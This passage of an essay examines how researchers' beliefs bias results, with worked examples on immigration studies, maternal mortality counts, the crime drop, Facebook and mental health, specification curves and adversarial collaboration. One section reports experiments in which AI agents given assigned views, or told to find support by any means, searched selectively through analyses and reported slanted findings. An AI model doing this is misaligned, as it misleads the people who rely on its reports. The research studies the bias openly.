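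A commenter on the blog post said his libertarian friends favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare programmes, while many left-wing academics who favour immigration would hate that result. If so, nobody can say which estimate counts as pro-immigration without knowing what the researcher thinks of welfare.

This objection is probably weaker for these researchers than for the public. About 55 per cent were sociologists and 27 per cent political scientists, and libertarians are uncommon in both fields. But Borjas and Breznau classified the teams only by their views on immigration law, so the proportion of libertarians is a guess. The direction of the gap is also easier to explain now than it would have been to predict. If pro-immigration teams had produced the lower estimates, someone could have said they were libertarians or were trying too hard to be fair.

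The organisers asked the researchers whether they believed that immigration reduces support for social programmes. Most did, including about 65 per cent in pro-immigration teams and 73 per cent in anti-immigration teams, and the correlation between this belief and views on immigration law was close to zero (−0.08). Borjas and Breznau found that the belief did not predict the estimates, and that adjusting for it hardly changed the gap between the two groups' estimates. If the gap were real, it would look more like an effect of what researchers wanted to find than of what they expected to find, which is hard to show with ordinary partisans. That inference fails if the pro-immigration researchers did not want the same result.

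### AI agents with assigned beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) randomly assigned political views to AI agents, programs built on language models that can write and run their own analyses, and observed every step of their work. This is not possible with human researchers. Some agents received a paragraph saying they were scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws, and others received one saying they wanted much looser laws. All had the same data as the human teams and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously.

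Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, and it could use all its earlier results to decide what to try next. It then chose one of its 100 models as its main finding. There were 20 agents for each belief, and one agent's analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap grew steadily over the ten rounds and widened again when the agents chose which model to report. The estimates reported by pro-immigration agents were on average 0.020 higher than those reported by anti-immigration agents. The same happened on questions about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. In all four cases, both the search across rounds and the final choice of model contributed substantially to the gap.

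Two agents with opposite beliefs found almost identical small negative effects in their simplest models, but their notes show that the agents interpreted these effects differently. The anti-immigration agent recorded a consistent finding that immigration lowers support. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries had probably distorted the results, and planned to compare each country with itself instead. That comparison was sensible, but the anti-immigration agent had just as much reason to make it. Ruth likewise looked for flaws only in the studies that contradicted her.

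Agents also favoured measures that supported their views. Models that measured immigration by yearly flow were more likely to give positive results, and pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using them. Human teams differed in the same direction, but only slightly. Pro-immigration teams used flows in 44 per cent of their models, and anti-immigration teams in 41 per cent.

Miao and colleagues repeated the experiment after randomly shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link between immigration and attitudes. The agents still reached opposing conclusions, so they could find support for either belief in data that contained none. The gap was 0.008, less than half as large as before.

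Reviewers passed most of the reported analyses. A different AI system read a summary of each of the 160 analyses on the four questions and passed 86 per cent as free of major errors, after another agent had checked the statistical tests and fixed them where necessary. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged a sample of 40, with three reviewers for each, and a majority passed 78 per cent. The human reviewers agreed with one another only modestly, so the exact figure is unreliable. But a reviewer who sees one defensible analysis cannot tell whether the analyst discarded 99 others.

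Miao and colleagues say that the agents reproduced 72 per cent of the human gap. But they sorted the human teams by belief in the hypothesis instead of by views on immigration law, so the comparison is not like for like. They labelled teams that expected immigration to reduce support "anti-immigration", although Borjas and Breznau had found that this expectation was almost unrelated to views on immigration law. They counted 516 human models as anti-immigration, while Borjas and Breznau counted 134. The human gap of 0.028 is therefore between people with different expectations, not different politics.

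### How unusual a reported result is

The agents saved every model, so Miao and colleagues could use the models to judge other people's results. They combined the models of pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral agents, kept the 4,392 that passed review, and checked where a given human estimate would fall among the models' estimates. Those estimates, sorted by size, form a specification curve, which shows the results of many reasonable specifications.

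Their measure is the m-value, short for "multiverse value". For a reported result,

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below it) and (share with a result at or above it)

The m-value resembles the more familiar p-value, but it measures how often another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result this extreme, rather than how often chance would give one if the same analysis were run on new data. One human team reported an effect about 12 standard errors below zero, which is overwhelming evidence by the usual test. The result's m-value was 0.03, so only about 1.5 per cent of the agents' analyses, or roughly 65 of the 4,392, came out that negative.

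If human researchers chose their analyses at random from the same collection, 5 per cent of their results would have m-values below 0.05. The actual figure was 13.5 per cent, and 40 per cent among the statistically significant human results. The middle 95 per cent of the agents' estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95 per cent confidence interval for a single analysis, so on this question the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the survey's limited sample size did.

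Miao and colleagues interpret the excess of extreme results as a sign of selective reporting. It could also reflect a difference in methods, since about a fifth of the human models were of kinds the agents never used. A low m-value doesn't make a result wrong, because if most analysts make the same mistake, the one who avoids it will look extreme. The m-value also depends on which agents are used for comparison, although a rival AI system gave very similar m-values for the human results.

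### Stated beliefs and orders to search

Bertran and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that stated beliefs made much less difference. They used four language models and three datasets: the football data, a trial of whether AI tools speed up programmers, and a survey of Americans' television habits and political views. They told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false and others that it was probably true. They told two further groups to search for supporting results, one of them by any means.

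Of 4,946 analyses, 3,303 passed an automated check. The sceptical and believing agents differed only modestly in how often they concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. Orders to search made a far bigger difference. The gap between the sceptics and the agents with the strongest orders was 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The check narrowed this gap but did not close it, rejecting more than half of the analyses by agents with orders to search and just over a fifth of the others.

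The experiments differ in ways that could explain the contrast. Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 models and pick one, so even a slight preference had many chances to affect the result. They also told the agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible, and began each round with the instruction "Recall your perspective on this research question," which made the perspective more like an order than a belief. Bertran and colleagues fixed exactly what each agent had to estimate, which leaves less room for choice. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Miao and colleagues still found a gap when they also fixed what the agents had to estimate.

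Neither experiment can show how often human researchers behave like this. Because language models learn from human writing, an agent given the role of a campaigning scientist may act as people imagine such a scientist would. The agents' results do show that a biased search through analyses of the immigration data can produce the desired result, and that the bias can be hard to spot in a finished report.

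### Reviewers and published research

Even if every researcher were unbiased, published research could still be biased if reviewers favoured conclusions they liked. Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments on this. In a 1975 study by Stephen Abramowitz and his colleagues, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. Its two versions were identical except that the activists had better mental well-being than other students in one and worse in the other. Left-leaning psychologists gave higher ratings to the version in which the activists had better well-being. In 2022 Henning Finseraas and his colleagues reported a similar experiment in Norway, using a fictitious study of relations between the majority and minorities. Researchers thought the same design was better when the study's conclusion suited left-liberal views.

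Like the early experiments on the death penalty, these experiments can't separate what reviewers want to be true from what they already believe. But the effect on the literature is the same either way. Suppose unbiased teams submit 50 papers with welcome conclusions and 50 equally good papers with unwelcome ones, and reviewers accept 30 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. Readers will see 15 papers with welcome conclusions and 10 with unwelcome ones.

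Zubin Jelveh, Bruce Kogut and Suresh Naidu found that the language of economists' articles correlated with the economists' political partisanship. This fits the idea that researchers' politics shape their estimates, but it doesn't establish the cause. The correlation could come from biased analysis or biased reviewing. It could also come from the choice of subject, if economists on the left write more about inequality and those on the right more about taxes.

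## Tests that tell rival causes apart

Whatever a person's motives, their explanation of a trend needs a test that it could fail and a rival explanation could pass. Before testing explanations, it is worth checking that the trend exists.

### Is the trend real?

Official figures suggest that pregnancy has become much more dangerous for American women this century. The maternal death rate counts women who die of pregnancy-related causes while pregnant or within six weeks afterwards. According to NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, the rate rose from 9.7 deaths per 100,000 births in 1999–2002 to 23.6 in 2018–2021. People have attributed the rise to mothers being older, obesity, gaps in health insurance and racism in hospitals.

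The way maternal deaths were counted also changed during this period. Doctors and coroners used to leave many pregnancies off death certificates, so in 2003 states began adding a box to mark if the woman had been pregnant. By 2017 every state had one. The box picked up deaths that the old certificates had missed, but it was also easy to tick by mistake, and even rare mistakes matter when true cases are rare too. Suppose 40,000 women of childbearing age die of illness in a year with 4 million births. If certifiers tick the box wrongly for one in a hundred of these women, they add 400 maternal deaths, or 10 per 100,000 births, which would double a true rate of 10.

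*Causes contributing to the excess maternal mortality risk* cites checks that did find such mistakes, with over-reporting of 21 per cent in four states and 50 per cent in Texas. *Improving US maternal mortality reporting by analyzing literal text on death certificates* examined the 1,691 maternal deaths recorded in 2016 and 2017. The certifier had mentioned pregnancy somewhere other than the pregnancy checkbox in only about 36 per cent of them. In the rest, the most common causes were circulatory disease and cancer, much as they are among women of that age in general.

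*Maternal mortality in the United States* (Joseph, Lisonkova and colleagues, 2024) counted maternal deaths without using the pregnancy checkbox on death certificates. It included a death only if the certifier had mentioned pregnancy among the causes. By this count, the rate hardly changed, from 10.2 per 100,000 births in 1999–2002 to 10.4 in 2018–2021.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which publishes the official figures, objected that this method misses many real maternal deaths. A certifier who has ticked the box may not also write "pregnant", so the stricter count could have stayed flat even if real deaths rose while certifiers came to rely on the box. *Pregnancy-related death rates by county, race, and ethnicity in the US, 2000–2019* adds that the rate was still rising between 2018 and 2019, when every state already had the box, and that the box can't explain why Black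 and Native American women die more often than white women. The official rate then climbed to 32.9 in 2021, but COVID-19 killed many pregnant women that year.

The pregnancy checkbox on death certificates probably explains most of the increase in the recorded US maternal death rate up to 2017. Neither the official count nor the corrected one gives a reliable figure for the rest of the rise, so someone who blames obesity or bad insurance for a 144 per cent increase may be explaining something that mostly didn't happen. But correcting the trend doesn't show why the real deaths occur, or whether 10 per 100,000 live births is an acceptable rate.

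### Did people change, or did the population?

A trend can be real without anyone behaving differently, because the overall rate in a population depends on the size of each group as well as the rate within it. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate the effects of changes in group size from those of changes in the rates within groups.

In a hypothetical country, 60 per cent of workers have factory jobs and 40 per cent have office jobs. Twenty years later the shares have swapped, and the union membership rate has fallen by 5 percentage points in both groups.

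| | Share of workers | Share who belong to a union |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 60% → 40% | 50% → 45% |
| Office workers | 40% → 60% | 20% → 15% |
| All workers | | 38% → 27% |

Membership has fallen by 11 points overall. To find out how much of this comes from the change in the workforce, multiply each group's change in share by its average rate over the two dates, and add the results:

−0.2 × 47.5 + 0.2 × 17.5 = −9.5 + 3.5 = −6

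To find out how much comes from behaviour, multiply each group's change in rate by its average share:

0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−5) = −5

A conservative might say that workers have lost interest in unions, while a progressive might say that employers have driven unions out. Both explanations cover only 5 points of the 11-point decline. Membership would have fallen by the other 6 points even if factory workers and office workers had each been just as likely to join as before.

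The answer depends on the groups the analyst picks. If younger workers had replaced older ones inside the factories, also dividing the workforce by age might move some of the 5 points from behaviour to population. The method also doesn't show what caused the changes it measures. If employers had closed factories to get away from unions, the progressive's explanation would account for some of the 6 points too.

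A popular explanation for the fall in American crime in the 1990s is that the large generation born after the Second World War grew too old to commit much of it. Ouimet (2002), in *Explaining the American and Canadian Crime Drop in the 1990's*, considers this one of the most promising explanations. According to his figures, people aged 20 to 34 went from 25.1 per cent of the American population to 20.5 per cent during the decade, while the homicide rate fell by 42 per cent. Even if people of that age had committed every homicide, their smaller share of the population would have lowered the rate by only 18 per cent, less than half of the fall. If they were three times as likely to kill as everyone else, it would have lowered the rate by only about 6 per cent. Most of the fall must therefore have come from changes in behaviour within age groups.

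### When, where, who and how much

Possible causes of a change in behaviour often differ in when they began, which places and groups they reached, and how large an effect they could have had. In *Understanding Why Crime Fell in the 1990s* (2004), the economist Steven Levitt compared causes mainly by the size of their effects. He multiplied the change in each possible cause by an estimate of its effect. For example, the share of Americans in prison grew by about 40 per cent, and he assumed that each 1 per cent increase lowers homicide by 0.3 per cent, so he attributed a fall of about 12 per cent in homicide to prisons.

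| Cause | Estimated effect on homicide |
|---|---|
| More prisoners | −12% |
| Legal abortion from the 1970s, and so fewer unwanted children who might become criminals | −10% |
| The end of the crack cocaine epidemic | −6% |
| More police | −5 to −6% |

The causes Levitt credited together account for about 33 or 34 points of a 43 per cent fall between 1991 and 2001. He thought that the strong economy, the ageing population, new policing strategies, gun control, concealed-carry laws and the death penalty had done little to cause it. His conclusions don't suit either party. Conservatives would like his finding on prisons but not the one on abortion, and he gave little credit to either gun control or concealed-carry laws.

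This method's weak point is its estimate of each effect, which comes from other studies and may be wrong. Comparing places provides a check. Ouimet compared the United States with Canada, where crime was falling at the same time.

| Change, 1991–1999 | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide rate | −42% | −43% |
| Burglary rate | −38% | −35% |
| Car theft rate | −36% | +3% |
| Police officers per head | +11% | −11% |
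| Imprisonment rate | +42% | −3% |

If Canada shows what would have happened in the United States without the extra prisoners and police, then those prisoners and police had almost no effect on homicide, whereas Levitt's estimates imply that they reduced it by 17 or 18 per cent. Canada is a fairly good comparison because the American homicide rate had stayed at around 3.6 times the Canadian rate since 1962. McCrary and Sanga, in *General Equilibrium Effects of Prison on Crime*, made a similar comparison that included England and Wales, and concluded that a five-fold rise in American imprisonment had not made the public correspondingly safer.

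Levitt's defenders could reply that something else was lowering homicide in Canada by just enough to make up the difference. That would be a coincidence, but crime trends in the two countries didn't always match, as the figures for car theft show. Ouimet also compared 48 American states and found almost no correlation (0.085) between changes in imprisonment and changes in homicide from 1993 to 1998. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since states may imprison more people because they have more crime, which would hide any benefit.

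Other explanations have trouble accounting for when, where or among whom crime fell. Ouimet notes that police forces adopted their new tactics after crime had started to fall, and that crime also fell in cities where policing had changed little. The abortion theory predicts a fall in offending among people born after the early 1970s, but Farrell, Tilley and Tseloni (2014) point out in *Why the Crime Drop?* that offending fell among older people too. Legal abortion could still have added to a fall that had other causes.

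Farrell and his colleagues used such objections to test 17 explanations for the fall in crime. They asked whether each could apply in several countries, fitted the preceding decades of rising crime, allowed for increases in some crimes, such as phone theft, and allowed for crimes falling at different times. Only better security, such as electronic immobilisers in cars and stronger locks on houses, passed all four tests. The evidence on car theft is good. In Australia, for instance, thieves turned to older cars as new ones became harder to steal. The link to homicide is more speculative because it relies on the idea that most criminals start with theft, so that fewer thefts eventually mean fewer violent criminals.

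These researchers had argued for the security explanation before they drew up the checklist. That explanation can answer the phone theft question more easily than most others, because early mobile phones were easy to steal, whereas a fall in the number of criminals should reduce every kind of theft. The checklist works best if one cause explains the whole fall in crime. Prisons can't explain a fall that Canada shared, but they might have caused part of the American one.

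### The surge of 2020 and the fall since

Homicides in the United States rose by 29 per cent in 2020, the largest one-year increase on record. Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) lists several possible causes, including unemployment and school closures during the pandemic, a surge in gun sales, and a retreat by police after protests against police violence. Conservatives have tended to stress the police retreat, while progressives have tended to stress the pandemic and gun sales.

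Researchers at the Brookings Institution used timing to argue that the pandemic caused the 2020 rise in US homicides. According to NCJA, a criminal justice association, they found that homicides began to rise rapidly in mid-April, about six weeks before a police officer murdered George Floyd and the protests began. Brookings' *Why did US homicides spike in 2020 and then decline rapidly* (2025) also compares cities, and reports that homicide rose more where more young men in poor neighbourhoods had lost their jobs and more teenage boys were out of school.

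An early start to the rise in homicide doesn't rule out the police as a cause of what happened from June onwards. Planetizen, a website about city planning, objects that unemployment also rose steeply between 2006 and 2010, while the homicide rate fell from 5.7 to 4.8 per 100,000 people. Most other rich countries also lost jobs and closed schools in spring 2020 without anything like a 29 per cent rise in homicide. If the pandemic was the main cause, its effect was probably so large because of something more particular to the United States, such as the number of guns.

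Homicide has since fallen by more than it rose, though over a longer period. The FBI's 2025 figures, published in August 2026, show 18.1 per cent fewer murders than in 2024. According to ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026), the rate was 4.1 per 100,000, tied with 1955 and 1956 as the lowest since 1900. ABC News' *US on track to have historically low number of homicides in 2026* (2026) reports that homicide fell by another 18 per cent across 30 cities in the first half of 2026.

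Politicians and their supporters soon claimed credit for the fall in homicides. President Trump told a police academy in New York that "we ended the war on police". Elon Musk, his former adviser, credited the jailing and deportation of repeat violent offenders, according to Deseret News (2026). Gelb (2026), who runs the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank in Washington, writes in *Homicides Are Down. Who Deserves Credit Is the Wrong Question* that Trump has also pointed to immigration enforcement and the National Guard. Others, Gelb writes, credit social spending during the pandemic and programmes that send community workers to the people most likely to shoot someone.

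Trump's explanation fits the timing poorly, since the fall began about two years before he returned to office in January 2025. His policies could have sped it up, and the fall in 2025 was the largest so far. But homicide also fell in cities with very different approaches to public safety, which Gelb gave as a reason not to credit any one leader or party yet. In Straight Arrow's *US homicide rate heading to new historic low* (2026), the criminologist John Roman said that crime was falling in suburbs and rural areas as well as cities, and in states run by either party. Few rural areas have community programmes, so these can't be the whole explanation either.

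A return to normal life after the pandemic fits the timing and the wide spread of the fall, but not its size. The homicide rate rose from about 5.1 in 2019 to a peak of 6.8 in 2021, and has since fallen by 2.7. Undoing the whole surge would explain at most 1.7 of that fall, or about 63 per cent, unless the pandemic left behind something that lowers violence, such as young people spending less time together in person. Axios' *Alcohol, AI and aging* (2026) reports that drinking, drug use and gun purchases also rose during the pandemic and have since gone down. Drinking and drug use could help explain both the surge and the fall. Gun purchases explain the surge better than the fall, because people still own the guns they bought in 2020.

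In September 2026 Gelb's council asked four dozen crime researchers to rate 48 possible causes of the fall. *What's Driving the Homicide Decline?* (Roberts, 2026) reports that 57 per cent called the easing of pandemic disruption a major cause, and that no other factor got a majority. Gelb says the researchers also rated community programmes and proactive policing highly, along with a mixture of the two in which police threaten likely shooters with prosecution and also offer them help. They gave little weight to the policies that Trump credits, according to *A survey of crime experts deflates the 'Trump effect'* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason.

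The ratings were anonymous, and the researchers had spent two days going through the evidence. But the ratings were still opinions, and criminologists have priors and specialities too. Gelb had said in August that the cause was far from clear.

### Natural experiments

Comparing places is risky because places that differ in one way usually differ in others. A natural experiment reduces this problem. It is an event that exposes some groups and not others to a possible cause, for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

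Social media use and unhappiness among young people rose together, which is weak evidence that one caused the other, though it is partly why many people suspect social media. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used Facebook's gradual spread to test for an effect. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages before opening to the general public in 2006. The paper matched these dates with a long-running survey of students' health, and compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it.

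Invented figures for the share of students with symptoms of depression show the basic calculation.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College that received Facebook in between | 20% | 26% | +6 |
| College still waiting | 24% | 27% | +3 |

The effect of Facebook would be 6 − 3 = 3 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Because the calculation uses only the changes, it doesn't matter that the second college had more depressed students to begin with. The estimate is right only if the first college would also have changed by 3 points without Facebook. Nobody can observe that, but the staggered arrival makes it easier to believe, because any other cause would have had to spread from campus to campus on roughly the same dates as Facebook.

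*Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) reports researchers' finding that Facebook made students' mental health worse, and made them more likely to say that poor mental health had harmed their studies. Depression rose by 9 per cent and generalised anxiety disorder by 12 per cent. These increases are relative to the earlier level, so a depression rate of 25 per cent would rise to about 27 per cent. The researchers think this was probably because students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

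Facebook started with some of the most selective colleges. If students there were already becoming unhappier faster than students elsewhere, the estimate of Facebook's effect would wrongly include that difference. The researchers found no sign of this in the years before Facebook arrived. Students at colleges still waiting for Facebook may also have heard about it from friends or felt left out, which would make the estimate too small.

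Even a sound estimate for these colleges can't explain the national rise in unhappiness among young people. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the early site had profiles and friends but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. Its users were college students at computers, while people now worry mostly about younger teenagers with phones. Today's social media could be much more harmful than the 2004 site, or less harmful, and the study can't show which.

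The size of the effect is also a problem. If depression in some group had doubled, a 9 per cent rise would account for less than a tenth of the increase. The effect might have grown as people used social media for longer, but the study can't measure that well, because within about two years every college had Facebook and there were none without it to compare.

The subtraction that makes the method convincing also removes the effect of anything that happened to all the colleges at once. If students everywhere had become more worried about money, or more willing to admit to feeling depressed, the change would have appeared in both rows of the table and cancelled out. Such a cause could account for most of a national trend without affecting the estimate for Facebook.

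## Research procedures that limit the investigator's own views

A researcher who finds a good natural experiment still has to decide which groups to compare, which years to include and what to do if the result disappoints her. Some procedures require her to commit to these choices before she knows the result. Others give a say to someone who disagrees with her.

### Committing in advance

The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned in 1890 that people grow fond of their own explanations, as parents do of a child, and then notice mainly the facts that support those explanations. He recommended listing every reasonable explanation at the start, so that no single one became the favourite. In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt added that researchers should devise and run an experiment that would rule out at least one explanation whatever the result, then do the same with the remaining explanations.

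Testing a list of rival explanations works best when only one of them can be true. A fall in births can have several causes, so a study that rules out housing as the only cause leaves open whether housing accounts for a tenth of the fall or half. The list is also written by the investigator whose views it is meant to limit. Ruth could include culture but describe it so crudely that almost any study would refute it.

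With preregistration, a researcher publishes her hypothesis and her plan of analysis before she sees the data. An example from Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to analysing data in many ways, helps to explain what this prevents. An analyst with three ways of measuring something, two ways of cleaning the data, three statistical models and two methods of fitting them has 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 possible analyses. If there were no effect and the 36 results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent test is

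1 − 0.95^36 = 0.84

When a researcher tries several analyses of the same data, the chance of at least one false positive could be far above 5 per cent, though it would be lower than if the analyses were independent, because their results tend to agree. Naming the analysis in advance limits her to one.

A researcher who preregisters may happen to choose an analysis that gives an unusual answer, though, and as Short and colleagues point out, preregistration doesn't show whether the other 35 analyses would have agreed. Preregistration is also hard to enforce for social trends, because the figures are usually public already. Orben notes in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis on teenagers and technology, that researchers can't convincingly show that they haven't looked at data anyone can download. A researcher who knows from earlier work which analyses favour her side can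 also register one of those.

### Running all the reasonable analyses

A specification curve shows the results of all the reasonable analyses of a dataset, so researchers don't have to pick one. Psychologists studying screen use and teenagers' well-being have still drawn conflicting curves from the same surveys.

In 2017 Jean Twenge and her colleagues linked screen time to depression among American teenagers. Orben criticised their paper in a blog post. She then reanalysed the data with Andrew Przybylski, adding a British survey, and they published the results in 2019. The three surveys cover 355,358 teenagers. Orben's method had five steps:

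1. List the reasonable choices. One American survey had five questions about mental health. An analyst could use any one of them or combine several, which gives 2^5 − 1 = 31 measures of well-being. She could combine the answers in two ways, measure technology use in three ways, and either adjust for other factors or not. That makes 31 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 372 specifications.
2. Run them all. Each gives a coefficient. A coefficient of −0.035 means that teenagers whose technology use is one standard deviation above average have well-being 0.035 standard deviations below average.
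3. Sort the results by size and plot them, marking underneath which choices produced each one.
4. Check whether chance could have produced the curve. Orben made 500 sets of data in which technology use had no link with well-being, and drew a curve for each. None had a median as far from zero as the real one.
5. Compare the link with others in the same data.

These are the median coefficients.

| | American health survey | American school survey | British survey |
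|---|---|---|---|
| All analyses | −0.035 | −0.005 | −0.032 |
| Social media only | no separate question | −0.031 | −0.056 |
| Adjusted for other factors | −0.034 | 0.001 | −0.005 |
| Not adjusted | −0.035 | −0.013 | −0.068 |

So the link was tiny, though chance could not explain it. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, which Orben thought was probably too little to justify new policies. In the British survey, wearing glasses had a stronger link with low well-being (−0.061) than the technology measures did on average (−0.042). On the curve, the 2017 paper's result for social media was at the 12th percentile of the possible results, near the negative end.

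Twenge replied in 2022 with a group that included the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. They first reproduced the 2019 results, then changed four of the choices:

- They examined social media separately from television and other screens.
- They examined girls and boys separately.
- They stopped adjusting for factors that social media might itself affect.
- They gave each well-being questionnaire equal weight, however many parts it had.

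Among girls, the median coefficients linking social media to mental health were now between −0.11 and −0.24. These links were stronger than those for binge drinking, obesity or hard drugs.

Separating social media from other screens, and girls from boys, changes the question, because screen time could have almost no link with well-being among teenagers in general while social media has a clear one among girls. Orben's results are consistent with this, since her coefficients are larger for social media alone than overall. But someone who is free to divide teenagers by sex, age, app and symptom will probably find a strong link somewhere by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because Twenge and Haidt had been worried about girls and social media for years before 2022.

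It is harder to say what to adjust for. Orben's adjustments for the British teenagers included how close they were to their parents, which could fit into either of these diagrams:

social media → closeness to parents → well-being

social media ← closeness to parents → well-being

If social media makes girls quarrel with their parents, and the quarrels make them unhappy, a comparison of girls who are equally close to their parents will hide part of the harm. If girls who are already distant from their parents spend more time on social media and would be unhappy anyway, a comparison that ignores closeness will exaggerate the harm. Sewall and Parry's *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) uses simulations and specification curves to show how leaving out such common causes can bias conclusions. Both explanations could be partly right, and a survey of teenagers at a single time can't show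 which matters more.

The weights matter because a curve's median depends on how many analyses of each kind go into it. In the British survey, parents answered 25 questions about their child, and teenagers answered 24 about themselves. Each extra question doubles the number of possible combinations, so the full list of about 604 million specifications has twice as many based on parents' answers as on teenagers'. Orben ran 20,004 of them, split evenly between the two. The median was −0.046 with the teenagers' answers and about zero with the parents'. Parents may not notice that a child is unhappy, but Orben suspects that some of the link between mood and screen time in the teenagers' answers arises because the same person reports both. Calculation can't settle how far to trust each source, so anyone drawing the curve has to judge.

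### When a thousand analyses mislead

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, criticise the 2019 curve for including poor measures of well-being. They estimate a reliability of about 0.80 for the parents' full questionnaire and about 0.14 for a single question from it. A reliability of 0.80 means that 80 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences and the rest is noise. Noise multiplies the coefficient by the square root of the reliability, so a true coefficient of −0.20 would appear as about −0.18 with the full questionnaire and −0.07 with one question.

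Critics say the 2019 paper used more than 15,000 very short measures. That is the number of possible combinations of up to four questions, but Orben ran only 834 measures based on this questionnaire, so the problem is probably smaller than they suggest.

Their simulation is more persuasive. They generated data on 300 imaginary patients in whom inflammation raised depression, with a true coefficient of 0.20. Then they ran all 1,216 combinations of ordinary-looking analysis choices. The median coefficient was 0.01, and only 27 per cent of the results were significant. Someone who trusted the median would have concluded that inflammation had no effect.

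Much of the trouble came from adjusting for fatigue, which half of the analyses did. In the simulated data, both inflammation and depression cause fatigue. If two patients are equally tired and one has little inflammation, something else must be making that patient tired, often depression. Among equally tired patients, inflammation therefore seems to go with less depression. Running more analyses doesn't help if many of them contain the same mistake.

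Del Giudice and Gangestad advise researchers to combine analyses into one curve only if they have good reason to think the analyses are equally sound, to drop those that are clearly worse, and to draw separate curves if they can't tell. Short and colleagues recommend much the same and suggest preregistering the list of analyses and the reasons for it. This brings back the researcher's judgement, but readers can see where she used it. In research on teenagers and screens, readers can see that much of the disagreement is about a few choices in the analysis.

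A specification curve also can't determine whether an effect is large enough to matter. In *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause changes*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) prefer to compare heavy users with light ones. They cite a study of 10,904 of the same British teenagers, in which those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one hour. A small coefficient and a doubled risk can both accurately describe the same data.

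It also cannot explain why teenagers became unhappier over time, which Haidt and Rausch treat as a separate and harder question. Haidt argues in his newsletter, After Babel, that comparisons between individuals probably understate social media's part in the trend, because a girl who stays off Instagram may still suffer if all her friends are on it. This is plausible, but it means that a weak link between use and unhappiness would hardly count against his theory. Comparisons between whole places are a better test. Haidt and Rausch cite four studies, in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, in which mental health worsened where high-speed internet arrived. Those studies depend on the assumption that faster internet did its damage mainly through social media.

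Researchers who review a field also choose which studies to include. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared the reports that three American bodies published on teenagers and social media in 2023 and 2024. The Surgeon General's office wanted tighter limits on children's access, while the National Academies of Sciences cautioned against strict age limits. Together the reports cited 617 different academic articles, and fewer than 1 per cent appeared in all three. This is partly because one report ran to 287 pages and the others to 25 or fewer, which limited how many sources they could share. But two readers who trusted different reports would have relied on largely different evidence.

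### Working with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and write one paper about it. The 2026 *World Happiness Report* instead printed two separate chapters next to each other, one by Haidt and Rausch, who say they are "making the case for the prosecution", and one by Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski.

The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman proposed rules for this in 2001, after Hertwig and Kahneman had worked through a disagreement about errors in judging probabilities, with Mellers as arbiter. The main rules were roughly these:

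- Both sides agree on the design of a first study.
- Before it starts, each side says which results would change its mind and how it would interpret results it didn't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
- Both sides accept that the first study will probably not settle the matter, and each may propose another.
- The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other pulls out.
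- If the two sides still disagree at the end, each writes its own discussion, within a length fixed in advance.

Writing down each side's predictions before a study guards against hindsight bias, because neither side can later misremember what it predicted. If researchers also state in advance which results would count against their views, it is harder for them to blame the data source when those results appear.

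Kahneman used the method again near the end of his life. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income but levelled off between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had asked people how they felt at various moments of the day, found no levelling off. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers reanalysed the 2021 data in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), with Mellers as the third party. They found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people, at about $100,000 according to Knowledge at Wharton. In the middle range happiness rose steadily with income, and among the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000.

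Each side had made a mistake that the other was well placed to find. The questions in the 2010 study could identify unhappy people but couldn't distinguish happy people from very happy ones. Once nearly everyone in an income group says they were happy yesterday, the group's score can hardly rise, even if its members are getting happier. Killingsworth had assumed that income was related to happiness in the same way for everyone.

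The collaboration started from data that one side had already collected and analysed, so it was less strict than the 2001 rules require. Deaton took no part, and according to a note on the paper, readers should not assume that he endorses it. The finding is also a correlation, which doesn't show that a pay rise would make an unhappy person happier.

For *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science* (2023), Shulamit Kahn worked with Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams. Ceci and Williams had tended to find that universities treated women fairly, while Kahn had documented inequalities in economics. They spent five years combining studies from 2000 to 2020 and agreed on conclusions that did not fully match either side's earlier views. Women applying for permanent-track jobs did better than comparable men, and the sexes did about equally well in grants, journal acceptances and letters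 of recommendation. There was bias against women in teaching ratings and in pay, although the pay gap was smaller than people often say.

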